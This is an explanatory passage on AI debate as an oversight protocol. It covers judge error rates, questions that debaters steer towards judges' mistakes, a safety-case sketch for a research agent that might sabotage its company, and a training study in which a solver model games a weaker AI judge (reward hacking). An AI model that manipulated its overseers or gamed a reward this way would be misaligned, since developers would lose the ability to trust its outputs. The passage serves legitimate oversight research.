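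Elasky and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is only suggestive. With a critic, the successful judges scored within three points of the critic's own score, as they would have if they had copied its opinion. The review of their reasoning suggests that they didn't. But in the two pairings that failed, the critic had nothing better to offer, so even a judge that tested every objection might have gained nothing. Five pairings can't show which of the two conditions matters more.

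One critique gave nearly all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems. So when the judge can see everything, a protocol may need only an answer, one independent critique and a verdict. Further rounds may matter more when a dishonest debater is hiding evidence. This happened in the debates about stories the judges hadn't read, where judges who stopped early made avoidable mistakes.

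These judges were AI models, and it's uncertain how well the result carries over to people. A lay judge usually can't trace a program through a failing input, so they would have to take the same objection on trust. In the speed-limit case, a resident can check the objection "the earlier years had 322 and 341 injuries" against the city's records, but can't check "the study design is unsound" that way, even if it is true and comes from a better critic.

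Judges can also be swayed by things other than evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that presentation alone shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points. In an exploratory analysis of the judges' written explanations, those who relied on concrete physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The more accurate group may simply have read more carefully, so a test is still needed to show whether asking all judges to name the evidence behind their verdict would make them more accurate.

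## Where an oversight protocol can stop and ask a person

How often a debate reaches the right verdict depends partly on which claim the judge has to rule on. In OpenAI's original 2018 proposal for debate, nobody chooses that claim in advance, because the debate runs until one side gives up trying to change the judge's mind.

### A settled verdict can be wrong

This rule finds a claim on which the judge's opinion has stopped changing. An organiser can check whether the rule has worked by asking the judge's opinion after each statement. If the judge is still changing sides near the end, the debate hasn't settled anything.

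But a steady opinion can also be wrong. Suppose the judge in the speed-limit case firmly believes that slower traffic always means far fewer injuries. Alice argues that the new limit produced the whole 18% fall. Bob points to similar streets where injuries fell by 15% without a new limit, but the judge answers that those streets must have been different. If Bob has nothing else that would persuade the judge, he resigns and Alice's false claim wins.

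The 2018 paper raises this problem, in which Bob's argument may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. In its announcement of the proposal, OpenAI added that people might judge badly even after the debaters had narrowed the dispute to the simplest facts. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest measuring a debate design by how accurate its most persuasive answer is. The stopping rule helps find the most persuasive answer, but that answer's accuracy has to be measured separately.

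A debate may stop at a claim the judge doesn't understand. The 2018 paper imagines a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never encountered. The debaters narrow it down to one inference. They agree that a certain object is the partner of a second object, that there is only one such second object, and that nothing has more than one partner. Alice denies that the first object is therefore unique. A judge who has no idea what the objects are can still see that she is wrong. The judge has checked the inference but accepted its premises only because neither debater objected to them. The paper predicts that this will make readers uneasy, and asks whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

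### A judge who errs on a small share of questions

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute proposed a way to allow for such mistakes. In his model, H is the human judge, who answers questions, and M is a procedure that would reach a safe answer by putting many questions to H. For example, M might work through every argument and counterargument in a dispute and ask H for a verdict at the end of each. M is far too long to run in full, so a debate follows one path through it.

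If H's errors are random, M can cancel them out by asking enough times. If H is systematically wrong about something, M has to find other questions that avoid the mistake. Irving considers this demanding, so he makes the weaker assumption that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of some set of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Designers can deal separately with questions they know H gets wrong, perhaps by never asking them.

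Irving then adds a rule that lets Bob, the challenger, pick a set of questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own, as long as the set is at most a fraction ε of the collection. An honest Bob can use this to correct the judge's mistakes. Alice therefore needs an argument that still holds whichever set Bob picks.

Suppose Alice argues that lower limits usually work because 20 of 30 cities saw a reduction, and the judge has accepted all 20. If ε is 10% of these 30 questions, Bob can overturn three verdicts, which leaves 17 cities, still a majority. If only 16 cities had seen a reduction, Bob could reduce the count to 13 and Alice would lose.

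When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that withstands this fraction of errors. Irving is less sure what happens with real AI systems. Bob also can't write down his choice for every possible question, so Irving uses a saved copy of him, as in cross-examination. The organisers save the copy after announcing the main question, and ask it afresh at each end point whether Bob may replace the answer. They also test it on questions drawn from the collection to check that it doesn't claim more than its share. The copy would need to have thought through a lot in advance, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard.

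### Ordinary and steered questions

Whether a small ε makes the judge reliable depends on which questions it is measured on. Suppose people would answer 1% of a million ordinary questions wrong, which is 10,000 questions. A judge who receives one of the million at random is right 99% of the time. But the debaters influence which question the judge receives. If they steer every debate to one of the 10,000, the judge is always wrong, even though the 99% figure is still correct for ordinary questions. If they steer only 30% of debates, the judge's error rate is still 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 31%.

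The debaters needn't intend any of this. Training makes an AI system repeat whatever has won before, and a false argument is more likely to win if it ends on a question that people tend to get wrong.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) describes a small experiment in which an AI judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time and its errors followed no obvious pattern. When two debaters chose the pixels, one of them arguing for a wrong digit, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. The remaining errors were concentrated on eights and nines, because it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The paper attributes this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels belonging to the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to the gap that distinguishes a 5 from an 8. Debate made the judge much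 more accurate, but nobody could have predicted from its errors on random pixels which lies would succeed.

Irving's rule runs into the same problem. Suppose that the debaters' end points are 1,000 questions, all of which the judge gets wrong, and that ε is 1%:

| Collection used for the 1% | Answers Bob may replace | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters' 1,000 end points | 10 | At least 990 wrong verdicts stand |
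| The million ordinary questions | 10,000 | An honest Bob can correct all 1,000, but a dishonest Bob could overturn 1,000 right verdicts just as easily |

A reader of Irving's post raised the second difficulty in the comments. Bob chooses his set after hearing the main question, and only a tiny fraction of the questions people might be asked bear on any one dispute. He could overrule the judge on all the relevant questions and stay within his limit. Alice would then find it very hard to win even when she was right, so a limit large enough to protect against steering may make the protocol useless.

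The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion was to spend far more on some of the questions, for instance by giving teams of experts more time. Another was to raise ε until the AI system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly, though the person who suggested this didn't think it was an amazing option.

The first approach seems better, and it works best on steered questions, because the organisers can record every end point that trained debaters reach. If experts examined 300 of these end points at random and found no wrong verdicts, the error rate would probably be below 1%, since a judge who was wrong 1% of the time would make no mistakes on 300 questions only about 5% of the time. The experts would have to be right, and the organisers would have to repeat the exercise whenever further training changed the debaters.

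### Choosing the questions before the argument starts

Another defence is to give the AI system less control over what the judge checks. In the conference example from Zhang and colleagues, the organiser lists every requirement of the schedule before the conversation begins, so the AI system's answers can't change the list. The organiser may still follow up anything suspicious, provided that each check has a fixed chance of coming from the list. With 100 requirements and a 50% chance of drawing from the list, each check has at least a 0.5% chance of landing on a violated requirement, if there is one, whatever the AI system does. Finding an error at that rate is slow.

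In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic. Their method uses only one AI system. It requires a *robust* procedure, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers it relies on are wrong, so a judge can check a sample of the answers instead of all of them.

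Li and colleagues note that this approach assumes somebody has specified the whole procedure at the start, which limits how far the AI system can steer it. Few open-ended questions come with such a procedure. Robustness is also a demanding condition. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI-written legal contract that is too long for anyone to read in full. A few wrong verdicts would not much change an estimate of how well its clauses are drafted, but they would invalidate a finding that no clause could ruin the client.

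One suggestion for making a procedure more robust is to rephrase a question, or to ask several people and take the majority answer. Rephrasing may help when the wording confuses people, but a majority vote won't correct a mistake that most people make.

Li and colleagues' limit on sensitivity serves a similar purpose. For example, it rules out an argument that rests on a majority of 50 out of 99 published papers, since one bad paper would reverse the conclusion. The limit makes particular sense with human judges, who will almost certainly misjudge at least one of 50 papers.

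Dividing a question further can also make the result less reliable. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The person can multiply the grids directly or carry out five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time if done correctly. They wanted a wrong product to pass at most 5% of the time and a right one to fail at most 10% of the time:

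| Method | Wrong product passes | Right product passes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply directly | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |
| Five quick tests | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |

The five tests meet both targets, although a mistake in any one of them can now cause a correct product to fail. These figures come from assumptions about how tiring each task is. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication, that method also met both targets. Splitting a check is therefore worthwhile only when the smaller checks are much easier than the large one.

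### What a safety case would require of human judges

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company would use debate to train the agent to be honest. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make this argument convincingly, and they expect good human input to be one of its hardest parts.

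The sketch needs human verdicts to reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions judges will receive, which in Irving's terms are the steered questions. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones, which they propose to estimate with trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers, though good results there might not carry over to other subjects. In other subjects, they could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. The debaters in these trials would also have to be as skilled as the trained system, because weaker ones might never find the questions that people get wrong.

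Nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. It depends partly on how much harm a wrong verdict can do. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and try to limit the damage by keeping the agent in an offline data centre that the company regularly resets. They also exclude value judgements, the claims for which an error rate is hardest to define, from the agent's work.

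The company would put the agent's finished research paper through several debates and use it only if it passed them all. If a judge overlooks a certain flaw 30% of the time and the errors are independent, the flaw gets through five debates only 0.2% of the time. Extra debates don't help if judges always overlook the flaw.

Because human time is limited, an AI model would imitate the human judges in most debates. The sketch therefore needs a second bound, on how much the model's judgments differ from theirs. AI judges can react differently to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% when it had no assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

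Judges who make no mistakes at the end points can still approve a false conclusion if a word changes meaning between one claim and the next. Cross-examination guards against this, but Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind, doesn't include it. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* points out that more recent human debates, such as those run by Michael and colleagues, haven't used cross-examination either. It asks researchers to test whether the benefit of cross-examination can be reproduced, and suggests making small changes to the inputs of a protocol with human participants to see how much the outcome changes.

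Buhl and colleagues suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges more carefully, and letting debaters block the kinds of claims people tend to misjudge. Under the last suggestion, evidence about lay judges would directly determine which kinds of claims a debate can end on. If mock jurors overlook confounds, for example, a debater could refuse to let a debate end on whether a study's design is sound.

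### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of a debate a judge can read and still decide it correctly. Its measure, *Debate Query Complexity*, is the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) the judge must read to do so.

In one protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step of a long computation. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that step, which takes about 20 bits if there are a million steps, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Three more bits give the step's result and its two inputs, so the judge reads about 23 bits in all. For a computation with a trillion steps, the total rises to about 43 bits.

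Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 bits for a problem with a million bits of input. That is the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on every input bit. A long computation may take more, as the trillion-step example shows.

The measure leaves out most of what makes human judgement difficult. It ignores the length of the debate, so Alice's million written results don't add to the count. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob can always find the wrong step, and that the judge never makes a mistake. A person who misread each bit 1% of the time would get all 23 right only 79% of the time. Software could read the bits that give the location, but in an ordinary dispute the last few might stand for a question such as whether 400 injuries was typical for the city. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would affect the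 count. Their result is a good reason to think that a judge needs to look in only a few places, but it doesn't make the judge's verdict in those places more reliable.

### When a verdict becomes a reward

Developers want verdicts partly to train AI systems on them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many answers and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. If the reward is a judge's approval, the system may learn to win approval without giving correct answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Elasky and colleagues tested only a prerequisite for such training: whether a critic makes a weaker judge's verdicts more accurate.

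*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a training experiment at Google DeepMind that used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. In one version the judge saw only the solution, and in the other it also saw a critique. The model that wrote the solutions also acted as the critic, and in that role it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

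Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the solutions became less accurate and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model had learned to write in ways that raised the judge's scores. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Nobody altered the judge during training, so its decline must have come from the solutions it was reading. The model was steering the judge, and a test of the judge on the model's early solutions would have missed this.

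With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The highest accuracy the solver reached was only slightly better, but it largely kept that accuracy as training continued:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

The stability matters more than the two extra points because developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall if nobody has the right answers, and the rising reward would look like success.

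The benefit depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably have the same result unless designers restrict the players. But a short critique may not leave enough room to explain a subtle error.

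The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely confirmed them despite the instruction, because the reward favoured objecting. A judge should therefore treat an objection as weaker evidence of an error after training than before.

In a further test, a critic earned rewards for convincing the judge of the right verdict, which was determined from the known answers. This critic improved slowly, although another critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. An AI system can evidently detect that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince the judge.

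The problems were mathematical and the judge was an AI, and people may be fooled by different things. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder to detect in subjects without clear right answers.

### Choosing an end point for each kind of claim

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, identify five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-dependent judgement, disputed values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. Each kind of claim in the speed-limit example is affected more by some bottlenecks than by others, so a protocol needs a different rule for each kind. In the table, a dagger (†) marks a cell based on inference, and the other cells report what experiments tested or found.

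| Kind of claim | What the judge must be given | How reliable judges have been | What the protocol should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation: the report says that injuries fell by 18% | The matching passage and the text around it† | Experienced raters with the source judged 93% of clauses correctly (Krishna and colleagues) | Stop† |
| Calculation: from 400 to 328 is a fall of 18% | The figures and a tool that does the counting | Online workers found 42% of wrong figures with a spreadsheet and 86% with a tool (Jo and colleagues) | Use a tool, then stop† |
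| Context: the year with 400 injuries is a fair starting point | Wording that fixes the place, period and measure, plus the figures for other years† | Three annotators agreed on 82% of short claims, which doesn't show that they were right (Song and colleagues) | Divide further until both debaters accept the wording† |
| Cause: the lower limit produced the fall | A comparison group and an explanation of why it matters† | Mock jurors rated a study with a confound about as highly as a sound one (*I Spy with My Little Eye*) | Call an expert on the study's design, or wait for a dated prediction† |
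| Value: the city should extend the limit | A standard fixed before anyone sees the results, and the facts it depends on† | Accuracy has no agreed ground truth. Detailed guidelines raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 (Röttger and colleagues) | Divide off the facts, and let the people affected choose the standard† |

The whole last column is inference, because these experiments measured how well people judged claims and hardly any compared stopping at a claim with dividing it further. The reliability figures also come from claims that no trained debater had selected. Those claims are closer to Irving's ordinary questions than to his steered ones, so a protocol's designers should treat the figures as optimistic.

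Even the quotation row needs a safeguard, because a debater can choose a genuine passage that misleads. For example, a debater might quote a sentence about an 18% fall from a report that goes on to call the starting year unusual. The judge could correctly confirm that the report contains the sentence and still draw the wrong conclusion. The opponent should have a chance to add a passage from the same source before the debate stops.

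For calculations, a tool can do the counting, but someone still has to choose what to count and what to divide by. If the debaters disagree about that choice, their disagreement falls under the context row, and the debate shouldn't stop at the arithmetic.

Calling an expert means deferring to someone who also tends to be wrong on some questions. Calling one makes most sense after the debaters have narrowed the dispute. An expert may need weeks to say whether speed limits save lives, but may need only an afternoon to say whether the comparison streets were similar enough. The lay judge can then deal with the rest.

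Some disputes have no safe end point. The 2018 paper proposes that a debater should be able to say so and win, provided it can show that the question is too hard to settle. The paper treats honest ignorance as acceptable and successful lies as potentially disastrous. But pleading ignorance mustn't become an easy way to win every debate. Organisers would notice if debaters did it constantly, but might not notice if they did it too seldom. In the speed-limit example, the right verdict is that nobody can tell the cause from the counts for the two groups of streets, and a judge can give that verdict only if the protocol allows it.
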